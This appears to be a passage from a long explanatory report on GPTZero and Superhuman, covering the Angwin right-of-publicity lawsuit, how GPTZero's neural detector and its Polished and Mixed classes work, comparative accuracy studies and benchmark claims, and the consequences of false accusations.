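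The suit rests mainly on the right of publicity, which Schneider contrasts with copyright in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*. A copyright claim requires showing that a company copied someone's work, whereas the right of publicity covers the commercial use of a person's identity, including their name, without consent. Angwin can therefore win without showing that Grammarly copied any of her writing.

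Angwin makes four claims. Two are under the law of California, where Superhuman has its headquarters. One of these is under court-made law, and the other is under a 1971 statute that covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's name "on or in products" without prior consent. The third claim is under a 1909 New York law that requires written consent before a company uses a living person's name for advertising or trade. The fourth, an alternative to the others, is that Superhuman unjustly enriched itself. She is asking for damages, the profits the company made from the names, and an order against further violations.

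Superhuman's disclaimer may help it less than one might expect. Under California's court-made law, as Romer-Friedman and Berman set it out, Angwin has to prove that Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that she suffered harm. She doesn't have to prove that any user believed she had written the comments, though her lawyers allege that Grammarly designed the tool to give that impression.

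A ruling from the same court in July 2025 also favors her. Voice actors had sued Lovo, which sells AI-generated voices, for imitating them. The judge dismissed the copyright claim over the imitations because the AI voices were new recordings, but let the claims under the New York publicity law go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). This early ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, not whether Lovo had broken the law. It also concerned voices rather than names, though the New York statute covers both.

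Mehrotra told Times Higher Education that the claims were "without merit" and that the feature had been used very little. Angwin's lawyers believe that the company earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included it. The feature could have been little used even if the subscriptions earned that much, because Expert Review was one of about a dozen tools in the paid plan. If Angwin wins, the two sides will probably argue over how much of a $12 subscription her name and the others were worth. They will have at least one price for comparison. According to PC Gamer, another AI company later offered $2,000 for permission to imitate a journalist whose name Grammarly had used without paying.

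Angwin wrote in a *New York Times* essay, quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, that she would normally call for new legislation to deal with a new technology, but that in this case an old law was enough. The Authors Guild supports her suit but wants a federal law too, because authors' protection currently depends on the state they live in. It has also asked Congress to add explicit protection for authors' names to the No Fakes Act, a proposed law against unauthorized digital replicas.

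The suit was still pending when Superhuman agreed to buy GPTZero in June 2026. Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), then listed John G. Koeltl as the judge and showed no news coverage after the original filing. It is unclear whether he has ruled on any of the claims since then.

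## 2025 to February 2026: how GPTZero's present detector works

The detector that Superhuman agreed to buy has little in common with the app Edward Tian released in 2023, which relied on perplexity and burstiness. GPTZero now uses a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and trains it on documents already labeled by origin. During training, the network classifies a document, and software compares the result with the label and changes the values slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can classify new documents without anyone having specified which features of the writing it should use.

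Adam and colleagues, all of whom have worked at GPTZero, described the system in February 2026. They tested version 4.1b on English texts, but the detector changes often. *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, by Adam and Cui, reports 15 releases in 2025, and the detector had reached version 5.0 by November 2026. GPTZero's technology page still describes the same main parts, so the February account is probably a good guide to the overall design, if not to every detail.

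### The training data

GPTZero had about 28.6 million documents to choose from:

| Kind of writing | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| News | 16 million | 56% |
| Web articles | 8 million | 28% |
| Encyclopedia | 2.8 million | 10% |
| Academic | 1.25 million | 4% |
| Essays | 234,000 | 0.8% |
| Reviews | 173,000 | 0.6% |
| Questions and answers | 65,000 | 0.2% |
| Conversation | 32,000 | 0.1% |

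Essays make up less than 1% of the total, even though schools are GPTZero's core market. But GPTZero doesn't have to use the documents in these proportions, and can give more weight to essays or to accuracy on human writing. Adam and colleagues don't give the final mix.

GPTZero collects public datasets of human and AI text, and generates more AI text by prompting models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-source developers. Users can dispute a result they think is wrong. The company groups the disputed documents by similarity to find kinds of writing it should collect more of.

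GPTZero also has to update its training data as new LLMs come out. In summer 2025 it updated most of the training set, adding text from newer models and human writing edited with common grammar-correction apps, according to *GPTZero's Massive AI Detector Update for Summer 2025* (Napier, 2025). The resulting detector caught 95% of texts from GPT-5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, before GPTZero had trained it on any GPT-5 output. Some of what the network learns about one LLM therefore carries over to the next. However, Adam and colleagues list poor results on old, weak models such as GPT-2 among the detector's possible blind spots.

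### False shortcuts

A network uses whatever separates the two groups of training documents, including things that have nothing to do with authorship. For example, in HC3, a widely used collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, many of the human answers have a stray space before the period, unlike the ChatGPT answers. *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) tested a rule that labels a sentence human if it contains this spaced period and AI otherwise. The rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%.

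A network trained on such data could do well in tests without learning anything about writing. It might label a neatly typed student essay as AI because the spacing was correct. Adam and colleagues found similar quirks in a later version of HC3 and in a collection of scientific papers, where the human texts were entirely in lower case. They check for these differences with statistics and by hand before training. The detector also removes extra spaces from each document a user submits.

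The problem is still common in research. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examined ten sets of scientific documents from six public benchmarks. A simple statistical model that used only surface features, not content, matched or beat the winners of the competitions based on those benchmarks.

Cleaning doesn't catch everything. In *A New Dawn of More Meaningful AI Text Detection*, Adam shows that version 4.7b sometimes relied on headings. It classified one AI-written text as Mixed with its headings and as human without them. Adam says such cases were very rare and the company had to search a large dataset to find them. Since version 4.8b, released on 1 August 2026, the detector has ignored headings and shown them in gray.

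### Three classes and their subdivisions

The network classifies each document as Human, AI or Mixed. It divides AI into Pure AI, for text straight from an LLM; Polished, for human writing that an LLM has edited; and AI Paraphrased, for AI text that an LLM has reworded. When confidence in all three subclasses is low, the network can simply label the text AI. This hierarchy also helps it learn categories for which GPTZero has few examples.

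The technical report classes Polished as a subclass of AI, although a person wrote the original text. In the product, Polished is instead under Mixed, alongside documents that combine human and AI passages, according to both GPTZero's *What do AI subclass categories mean?* and Adam and Cui's page. It isn't clear why the two schemes differ. A teacher would probably react less strongly to "Mixed" than to "AI", so the placement could affect a student. It doesn't affect GPTZero's published comparisons with rival detectors, because Adam and Cui count every class except Human as AI in them.

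The Mixed class is GPTZero's solution to the ambiguity of a "50% AI" score. Here are possible results, with invented figures, for two essays that a two-class detector might both score at 50%:

| Essay | Human | AI | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half by a student, half by an LLM | 2% | 3% | 95% |
| One author throughout, but hard to classify | 46% | 48% | 6% |

In the first case the network classifies the essay as a mixture with high confidence, while in the second it can't determine who wrote it. To estimate how much of an essay is AI-written, a user has to look at how many sentences the detector marks as AI.

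Adam and colleagues tested the value of the third class, Mixed, by training three versions of the network. The first had a separate Mixed class. For the second, they labeled all mixed documents as AI, and for the third, they labeled each mixed document according to whichever source, human or AI, had supplied most of its sentences.

On documents with a single source, all three versions had an AUC of about 96%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one.

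The two-class versions couldn't return a Mixed verdict directly, so the researchers averaged the AI probabilities of each document's sentences and applied two cut-offs. For example, a document might be classified as Human if its average was below 20%, AI if it was above 80%, and Mixed in between. The version with its own Mixed class was more accurate on an internal set of 40,000 documents, a fifth of them mixed.

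That isn't surprising, since it was the only version trained to recognize mixtures. Averaging also brings back the original ambiguity, because twenty sentences at 50% have the same average as ten at 0% and ten at 100%. Adding the third class didn't noticeably hurt performance on ordinary documents, which is the more useful finding.

### Training on documents and sentences together

For each document, the network produces three class probabilities and a separate AI probability for every sentence. Training has to improve both, so GPTZero combines the errors in a single number, called the loss:

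L = Ld + αLs

Ld measures the error for the whole document. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, the same calculation that perplexity applies to individual words. If a document is Mixed, Ld is 0.22 when the network gave that class 80% and 2.30 when it gave 10%. Reducing Ld trains the network to classify documents correctly as Human, AI or Mixed.

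Ls measures the network's error on sentences, and reducing it trains the network to identify the AI-written ones. Sentences have only two classes, human and AI, because Adam and colleagues found no clear definition of a mixed sentence. When the network gives a sentence a 90% probability of being AI-written, the error is 0.11 if an LLM wrote it and 2.30 if a person did.

The value α determines how much the sentence errors count. If Ld is 0.22 and Ls is 0.60, an α of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.52, with a little over half coming from sentence errors. An α of 2 gives a loss of 1.42, most of it from sentence errors, so training would concentrate on reducing them. GPTZero doesn't disclose the value it uses.

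One run of the network produces both sets of results, which keeps the service fast. In a test with ten simultaneous users, half of the requests took less than 0.48 seconds.

### Polished texts

GPTZero needed a way to recognize human writing edited by an LLM because its detector used to mistake it for AI writing. For *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), researchers had several LLMs make small edits to human texts. GPTZero labeled 65% of the texts as AI after one of the LLMs, Llama 2, made "extremely minor" edits. Napier writes in *Behind the Scenes* that many students in a company survey said they wrote their own work and then asked an LLM for help.

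GPTZero creates examples by giving an LLM a human text and a single instruction, such as to improve the spelling and grammar. In one clumsy paragraph about a memoir, a student calls the author's house "nice and comsortabur". Even when the instruction mentions only spelling and grammar, the LLM changes the student's phrase "gave a loving mood" to "created a loving mood". With broader instructions, it writes "a warm, loving tone".

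GPTZero then discards results that differ too little or too much from the original. It keeps a text only if

τmin ≤ similarity ≤ τmax

where τmin and τmax are thresholds that it does not publish. Its measure of similarity is the Levenshtein ratio, which depends on how many single characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The ratio is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 as they diverge. Turning "comsortabur" into "comfortable" means replacing three of 11 letters, so the ratio is 8/11, or about 0.73. A comparison of meaning would be less useful, since an edited essay can keep its meaning while its style changes completely.

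The upper threshold removes texts that the LLM barely changed, because training on them could make the network label ordinary human writing Polished. The lower threshold removes texts so different from the original that an LLM could have produced them without it. Napier illustrates both with a news report about Scottish mountain plants. GPTZero rejected a version with only a few substitutions, such as "contributed to" for "led to", and another that reorganized the opening and added explanations. It accepted versions that kept the order of the facts but reworded most sentences.

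In the February 2026 test, the detector correctly labeled 4,175 of 4,631 polished texts, or 90%. It labeled 247 as AI, 205 as human and 4 as mixed. On average, the texts it labeled AI were less similar to their originals than the ones it labeled human, as one would expect near the two thresholds.

When GPTZero introduced the label, its detector recognized only 65% of edited documents and classified 24% as AI. The detector has probably improved, but the earlier test also used documents from an outside collection, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

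The later test uses GPTZero's own definition of polishing and doesn't measure how often the detector labels human writing as polished when no LLM has touched it. In that test, the detector still classified about one polished text in 19 as AI, the error most likely to hurt a student who used an LLM only for editing.

Outside evidence is less encouraging. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on peer reviews of research papers. GPTZero identified about 96% of the fully AI-written reviews, but it and all the other detectors struggled with human reviews that an LLM had polished. A separate class may still be the right approach. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for math-heavy scientific writing, has one because its developers' two-class detectors couldn't distinguish polished text from AI-generated text.

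### Long documents and doubtful results

A network can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so GPTZero divides a longer document into consecutive, non-overlapping windows and analyzes each one separately. It can put the sentence results back in order, but it needs a rule for combining the document probabilities from the different windows. Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as options but don't say which one the company uses.

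The choice can change the verdict. If three windows have AI probabilities of 5%, 10% and 95%, the average is 37%, the median is 10% and the maximum is 95%. Averaging also handles some mixtures badly. If a person wrote all of the first window and an LLM wrote all of the second, and the network classifies both correctly with complete confidence, the average is 50% Human, 50% AI and 0% Mixed, even though the document is a mixture. GPTZero may correct for this in a later step.

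Before showing a result, GPTZero adjusts the three probabilities and changes doubtful AI and Mixed verdicts to Human. Adam and colleagues chose this default because most users won't set their own threshold. Like a stricter threshold, it causes the detector to miss more AI text. A result labeled "uncertain" may therefore lean toward Human by design, and GPTZero advises users not to treat it as a clear signal either way.

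The adjustment also aims to improve calibration, the match between the detector's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure calibration, the researchers sort predictions into M groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in group m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the group's predictions that were correct, and conf is the group's average confidence. If the detector is 95% confident on average about 100 documents and gets 88 right, the gap for that group is 7 percentage points. The formula averages these gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

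On an internal set of 27,000 samples, the adjustment reduced the ECE slightly, from 0.074 to 0.070. The shift in errors from false accusations to missed AI text probably matters more to users.

GPTZero also sorts its results into confidence levels, but its pages give different error rates for the highest level. A help page updated in October 2026 gives an error rate below 2% for "highly confident" results, while the technology page says below 1%. The first figure fits better with *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?*, GPTZero's 2025 guide for software developers, which reports that the detector correctly classified 99.1% of human articles and 98.4% of AI ones at high confidence.

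Another safeguard is for non-native English writers, whom early detectors often flagged. GPTZero says a separate model predicts whether a text is likely to come from such a writer and passes that prediction to the detector.

### Tracing a verdict to sentences

Deep Scan, labeled Advanced Scan in the product, estimates how much each sentence affects the overall verdict. If removing a sentence would lower a document's AI probability from 90% to 60%, that sentence has a large effect. A sentence can also look like AI writing and have little effect. In a document full of equally suspicious sentences, removing one might lower the probability only from 99% to 98%.

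Deep Scan adapts two established methods, saliency and occlusion. Saliency uses the network's internal calculations to find which words would change the result most if altered. Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how the result changes. GPTZero combines them in a way that imitates the small changes people make when they edit, and gives each sentence a score. Deep Scan highlights in yellow the sentences that push the verdict toward AI and in green those that push it toward human, with darker colors for stronger effects.

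Adam and colleagues tested the scores on 100 documents by removing 5% to 50% of the sentences, starting with those that Deep Scan rated most influential. The AI probability fell, which suggests that the scores identify sentences that matter to the detector, though the researchers acknowledge that the link may be correlational rather than causal. GPTZero's *Understanding AI Detection Results with Deep Analysis*, which covers an earlier version of the tool, explains that removing an AI-like sentence can make others more important. The company warned teachers not to punish students based on individual highlighted passages.

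In a long document, the effect of any single sentence used to be hard to detect among all the others, so GPTZero now calculates the scores within chunks of several hundred words.

### Training against disguised AI text

Some users try to avoid detection with a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text to read as if a person wrote it. In response, GPTZero produces or collects AI text rewritten by general LLMs, specialized rewriting programs and commercial humanizers, and adds it to the training data labeled with its true origin. The company also attacks its own detector using full access to the network's internal values, which outsiders don't have, and trains the detector on the resulting texts.

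This work has to continue because the rewriting tools keep changing. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that it can also make a detector worse at classifying ordinary text. GPTZero still marks its paraphrasing label as a beta feature and says that its coverage of these tools is improving. When a weak tool hardly alters a text, the detector often labels it Pure AI instead of AI Paraphrased. The company considers this acceptable because the text is AI-written in either case.

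### What GPTZero keeps secret

GPTZero has not published the network's architecture or its training settings, including α. It also withholds most of its prompts for generating AI text, the proportion of rewritten text in the training data, and the full details of how Deep Scan works. Some of this secrecy protects the detector from people who want to evade it, and some presumably protects the company from competitors.

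Researchers can still test the detector from outside, because GPTZero gives them free access and has released many of its test texts and results. Adam and Cui complain that academic papers often treat a detector as if it never changed and fail to report which version they tested. The complaint is fair, but even researchers who record the version have to rely largely on GPTZero's announcements to learn what has changed.

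## 2025 and 2026: how accurate the two companies' detectors are

Researchers have tested GPTZero many times since 2025. In most tests, it wrongly flags about 1% of human writing or less and catches nearly all text that comes straight from a recent LLM. Its results vary far more on human writing that an LLM has edited and on disguised AI text. Superhuman's own detector, sold under the Grammarly name, appears in far fewer tests.

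### GPTZero's comparison with its rivals

Adam and colleagues compared GPTZero with two commercial rivals, Pangram and Originality, on five kinds of English writing. Each test set had 1,000 human texts and 1,000 corresponding AI texts. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast each generated a quarter of the AI texts.

The technical report gives recall and accuracy (the share of all texts classified correctly) but no table of false-positive rates. Since half of the texts are human, accuracy is simply the average of recall and the share of human texts that the detector got right. Therefore:

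false-positive rate = 1 − (2 × accuracy − recall)

For Originality on scientific abstracts, an accuracy of 96.5% and a recall of 95.1% give a false-positive rate of 1 − (2 × 0.965 − 0.951), or 2.1%. The other false-positive rates in this table come from the same calculation. They could be off by about 0.15 percentage points because of rounding.

| Kind of writing | GPTZero: recall / false positives | Pangram: recall / false positives | Originality: recall / false positives |
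|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 99.2% / 0.4% | 87.2% / 0% | 95.1% / 2.1% |
| Creative writing | 97.4% / 0% | 96.0% / 0% | 92.1% / 0.5% |
| Essays | 99.7% / 0.1% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 0.2% |
| Paper reviews | 99.7% / 0% | 97.2% / 0% | 94.9% / 1.9% |
| Product reviews | 98.3% / 0% | 88.8% / 0% | 82.6% / 1.8% |

Pangram flagged almost no human writing, but it missed about one in eight AI-written abstracts and one in nine AI-written product reviews. On essays, which matter most to schools, the three detectors were practically equal.

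The 94.9% for Originality in the technical report is probably a mistake. Adam and Cui's benchmark page lists the same 96.5% accuracy on paper reviews, but a recall of 98.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.3%. On that page, 94.9% is Originality's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, so someone seems to have copied the wrong column. If so, Originality caught more AI reviews than the report shows, and wrongly flagged many more human ones.

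The company also tested 1,100 human and 1,100 AI texts in 24 languages. GPTZero detected 97.6% of the AI texts, Pangram 94.9% and Originality 97.9%, but Originality also wrongly flagged about 15% of the human texts. The test averaged only 46 human texts per language, too few to show whether a detector is weak in any particular language.

The technical report's appendix describes different and mostly older test data, including 500 abstracts with AI versions by Mistral, and 300 pieces of creative writing with AI versions by GPT-4 and its predecessors. These descriptions are probably left over from an earlier draft. Most of Originality's scores in the main text match those on the benchmark page, which describes the newer sets.

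A bigger reservation is that GPTZero chose the material. It took the human texts from its own database. It says it left out those used in training, but the rest may still resemble them. Adam and colleagues themselves warn that results on such familiar data are too optimistic and can hide large differences between detectors.

Adam and Cui's page covers Grammarly's detector and a later version of GPTZero. Across four kinds of English writing, GPTZero's average recall was 99.6%, Pangram's 95.7% and Grammarly's 76.5%, all with false-positive rates of about 0.1%. Grammarly caught 95% of the AI paper reviews and 89% of the essays, but only 63% of the product reviews and 59% of the creative writing. It caught 15% of the AI text in the multilingual test, which suggests that its developers built it mainly for English.

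By these figures, a flag from Grammarly's detector is strong evidence that AI wrote the text, but the lack of a flag is little evidence that a person did, especially if the text is short or informal.

### Outside tests on unedited text

The most detailed independent comparison is by two economists. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novel excerpts, résumés and restaurant reviews. They had four LLMs write a counterpart to each passage. With every detector set to flag scores of at least 0.5, the error rates were:

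| Error | GPTZero | Pangram | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged | 0.71% | 0.00% | 0.11% |
| GPT-4.1 text missed | 0.25% | 1.31% | 16.06% |
| Claude Opus 4 text missed | 2.91% | 2.16% | 37.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 text missed | 0.85% | 1.51% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash text missed | 1.46% | 2.72% | 2.70% |

Jabarian and Imas rank Pangram clearly first, partly because of its results on short and disguised texts. The two detectors are closer in this table, where GPTZero missed less text than Pangram from three of the four LLMs but wrongly flagged about 14 human passages, while Pangram flagged none.

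GPTZero also gave those 14 very high scores. Its false-positive rate was the same at a threshold of 0.1 as at 0.9, so a teacher who acted only on scores above 0.9 would have falsely accused just as many writers. This helps explain why GPTZero did poorly when the researchers allowed extremely few false positives and much better when they allowed 1%. On passages under 50 words, it rarely flagged human writing but missed substantially more AI text than Pangram.

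Epoch AI tested newer versions in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction authors and scientists. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of them, while Originality flagged 19. The false-positive rates of GPTZero and Pangram could still be above zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 495 independent passages, and these were not fully independent, since each author supplied five.

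Epoch AI then asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write new passages. When the prompt was only a few words long, GPTZero missed 2 of 297 passages and Pangram missed none. When the models were given five passages by a real author and asked to imitate the style, GPTZero missed 11%, Pangram 10% and Originality 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with GPTZero missing 24% of the scientific imitations and 36% of those by Gemini. A student could do the same without any special tool by pasting in a few old essays.

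*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) puts GPTZero further behind Pangram, with an average accuracy of 90.9% against Pangram's 98.2%. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include Pangram staff, tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. The detectors disagreed about 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote the articles, so the comparison shows only that GPTZero labeled fewer of them AI.

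### Non-native English writers

Early detectors wrongly flagged most of the TOEFL essays in the 2023 Stanford study. The best recent evidence on whether GPTZero still has this problem comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which analyzed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. ChatGPT almost certainly didn't influence the applications from 2020 to 2022, because the last deadline was only a day after its release.

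GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of these early applicants and Pangram 0.3%, counting only high-confidence "AI" verdicts. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector, but they also ran Pangram and reached similar conclusions.

The 0.8% is the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay, and each applicant submitted about five. If errors are independent across essays, the error rate per essay is about 0.16%. A student whose university checks 40 essays over a degree would then have about a 6% chance of at least one false flag. But the errors may cluster, with most students never getting one and a few getting several.

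These low rates depend on how the researchers used the detector. When they also counted "Mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. They also stripped headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the files before the analysis, which changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else. A teacher who pastes in a whole document, including the assignment question, may therefore get a less reliable result than the researchers did.

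Applicants to a competitive graduate program also write better English than most learners, so GPTZero may make more mistakes in an ordinary language class.

Research on other detectors suggests that the problem lies in particular methods rather than in detection itself. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers and on versions corrected by human editors. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Four simple programs that use word probabilities directly flagged nearly every document, while Binoculars, which corrects for how predictable a passage should be, flagged almost none. Human editing made some detectors more likely to flag a manuscript and others less likely.

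*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three families of detectors. The non-native texts did not have lower perplexity than the native ones, so the original cause of the bias may not have been present in Czech. Neither study tested GPTZero or Grammarly by name.

### Human writing edited by an LLM

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* covers conferences that allow reviewers to use AI for polishing but not for content. GPTZero labeled 1% of purely human reviews as AI, and 3.4% of human reviews that an LLM had polished. The rate for polished reviews ranged from 1.3% with GPT-5 to 9.2% with Qwen-3-30B, a smaller Chinese model. A large conference can receive 75,000 reviews, so if reviewers polished all of them, a 3.4% rate would mean about 2,550 false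 accusations.

In the same data, GPTZero was better at detecting polished reviews. It labeled only 10.5% of them as human and about 86% as "Mixed", the category its product uses for polished text, while Pangram labeled 75% as human. A conference that bans all AI use would catch far more polishing with GPTZero. One that allows polishing would have to ignore the "Mixed" label, which would also let through reviews that are half AI-written.

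In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite 642 published abstracts. GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 38% of their rewritten versions and 49% of the rewritten recent abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% and 80% of these rewritten groups, respectively. Karr and colleagues conclude that using detectors penalizes acceptable editing.

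Their instructions weaken that conclusion. They told Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and make at least some changes, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Many teachers would want to know about that kind of rewriting. The study does show that a single score poorly separates rewriting an abstract from writing one from scratch. GPTZero flagged up to half of the rewritten abstracts and about 85% of those Gemini wrote from scratch using the article.

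The researchers also ran the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 through GPTZero, which flagged 9% of them. The rate was 1% in chemistry and 15% in both theology and political science. The difference could reflect either real AI use or a weakness in the detector.

Grammarly's ordinary corrections seem much less risky, at least with Pangram. In the study of peer reviews, researchers accepted every suggestion Grammarly made on 100 human reviews. Pangram then labeled 89 human, 11 mixed and none AI. The researchers didn't repeat this test with GPTZero, so it's unclear how the detector Superhuman is buying treats text corrected by Superhuman's product.

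Accuracy on edited text can also change whenever a new LLM comes out. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts and on 400 AI-rewritten abstracts for each of several LLM versions. Pangram wrongly flagged one of the human abstracts. It labeled between 27% and 45% of the rewritten ones fully human, depending on the discipline, and the share also depended strongly on the LLM version. GPTZero's detector also learns from examples, so new LLMs probably affect it too.

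### Disguised AI text

The tests disagree most about humanizers. This table shows how much humanized AI text each detector caught.

| Test | Rewriting tools | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT | about half or less in most genres | nearly all longer texts |
| Adam and colleagues | 9 services and other methods | 93.5% | 49.7% |
| Adam and Cui | more than 12 services and other methods | 91.8% | 68.1% |
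| *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* | Undetectable AI | 86.7% | 92.8%, about half of it as "Mixed" |
| Karr and colleagues | Undetectable AI, version 11 | 4% | 2% to 3% |

GPTZero's own tests also covered Originality, which caught 57.3%, and the later one gave Grammarly 11.2%.

GPTZero had an advantage in its first test. Adam and colleagues trained the detector on output from a list of commercial humanizers, and they refer to the same list when describing the nine services in the test. The 93.5% therefore measures how well GPTZero recognizes tools its developers have studied. That is useful because students use those tools too, but it is weak evidence of how well GPTZero would recognize a new humanizer.

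Undetectable AI produced opposite results in two studies. One used peer reviews of about 350 words and the other used abstracts of about 180, and the versions of the tool and the detectors may also have differed. A single detection rate for humanized text therefore applies only to the tool tested and the month of the test.

Humanizers can also backfire on honest writers. In the study of peer reviews, GPTZero labeled 3% of one set of LLM-polished human reviews as AI, but 66% of reviews of this kind after Undetectable AI had rewritten them. A student who runs a legitimately polished essay through a humanizer to avoid a false accusation could make one much more likely.

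### RAID and Superhuman's claim to first place

Superhuman's main evidence for its detector is a benchmark called RAID, which a team led by the University of Pennsylvania released in 2024. Penn Engineering describes it as the first standardized benchmark for testing detectors, with a public leaderboard. RAID contains more than six million texts by 11 LLMs: GPT-2, GPT-3, an early ChatGPT model, GPT-4, and seven models of the same period from Cohere, Meta, Mistral and MosaicML.

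RAID also alters every text in 11 ways that might fool a detector, such as adding misspellings, swapping in synonyms or replacing letters with lookalike characters. To compare detectors fairly, it sets every detector's threshold so that they all wrongly flag the same share of human texts, for example 1%, and then measures recall.

When Superhuman announced the GPTZero deal, it said its own detector ranked first for quality on RAID after tests on more than 670,000 "real-world texts". Grammarly had made the same claim by February 2026. GPTZero had also used RAID in its advertising, calling itself the most accurate commercial detector in North America because it caught 95.7% of RAID's AI texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

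*MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) records the leaderboard as of 23 September 2026. The first two columns of figures, AUC (how well a detector ranks AI texts above human ones) and recall, include the altered texts.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Same recall, unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 99.87% | 98.21% | 99.69% |
| MELD | 99.82% | 99.24% | 99.40% |
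| QuillBot | 99.62% | 98.10% | 99.24% |
| GPTZero | 99.25% | 92.93% | 95.72% |

Grammarly still ranked first by AUC and on unaltered texts. With altered texts included, it had lost first place for recall to MELD, a free detector that Li and colleagues developed themselves. Superhuman's claim was still defensible in September, but only on some measures.

The ranking is evidence that Grammarly's detector can separate human from AI text across a wide range of material. But the 11 LLMs are long out of date, and RAID publishes 90% of its main dataset for training, so a developer can train a detector on the same LLMs, alterations and kinds of writing that will appear in the test. The test covers news, film reviews, abstracts, poems, Reddit posts, recipes, book summaries and Wikipedia articles. It includes no student essays, although Superhuman aims its claim largely at schools.

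The 670,000 texts also include only about 56,000 different ones, because each appears once in its original form and 11 times with alterations. LLMs wrote most of the originals for the benchmark, so "real-world" is an odd description.

Adam and Cui's results on newer LLMs suggest how much the age of the test matters. QuillBot's recall was 99% on RAID's unaltered texts but 45% in their comparison. Grammarly's fell from nearly 100% to 77%, while GPTZero's rose from 96% to nearly 100%. Part of the drop for QuillBot and Grammarly comes from their products' settings, which are stricter than the 1% false positives RAID allows. GPTZero also ran Adam and Cui's comparison and had an interest in the result. But the company had already reported that its own RAID score rose above 99% without the discontinued LLMs, which fits the same pattern.

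### What errors cost

In February 2025 a student in the executive MBA program at Yale's School of Management sued the university, which had suspended him for a year after accusing him of using AI in a final exam. Yale's evidence included results from GPTZero. The student denied the accusation and argued that AI detectors are unreliable, particularly for non-native English speakers like him. Because he sued Yale and not GPTZero, a court could decide the case on whether the school's procedure was fair, without ruling on the detector's accuracy.

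Other detectors have been involved in such disputes too. Bloomberg reported on students falsely accused of cheating, including one who said that Turnitin had checked her work. In 2026 a section of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, 18% of its submissions, for substantial AI use as measured by Pangram. The organizers looked for papers in which Pangram had flagged a large share of the passages, and also checked what the authors had declared about their use of AI. These precautions make a mistake less likely than it would be in a verdict based on one short text.

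Companies can also face regulatory action for overstating accuracy. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed order against Workado, a small company that had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. The Commission said independent testing showed the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, barely better than chance. Workado had said it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the Commission alleged that the underlying model worked effectively only on academic writing.

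The Commission made the order final in August 2025. The order bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It doesn't apply to GPTZero or Superhuman, and both have much better evidence than Workado had. But a claim to be the best detector for students has a milder form of the same weakness when the benchmark supporting it contains no student essays.

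## December 2025 to spring 2026: GPTZero moves beyond detecting AI text

An AI detector gives a teacher a score that the teacher can't check against a source. By the time Superhuman agreed to buy it, GPTZero also offered a program that checks whether a document's references exist and another that records how someone writes. Its newest product, AI Vision, applied AI detection to social media feeds.

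### How Hallucination Check works

An LLM can write a reference that looks ordinary but cites a paper that doesn't exist, or gives a real paper the wrong authors. GPTZero launched Hallucination Check in January 2025 to find these hallucinated citations. *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, written for the company by Shmatko and Esau, explains the steps in the check.

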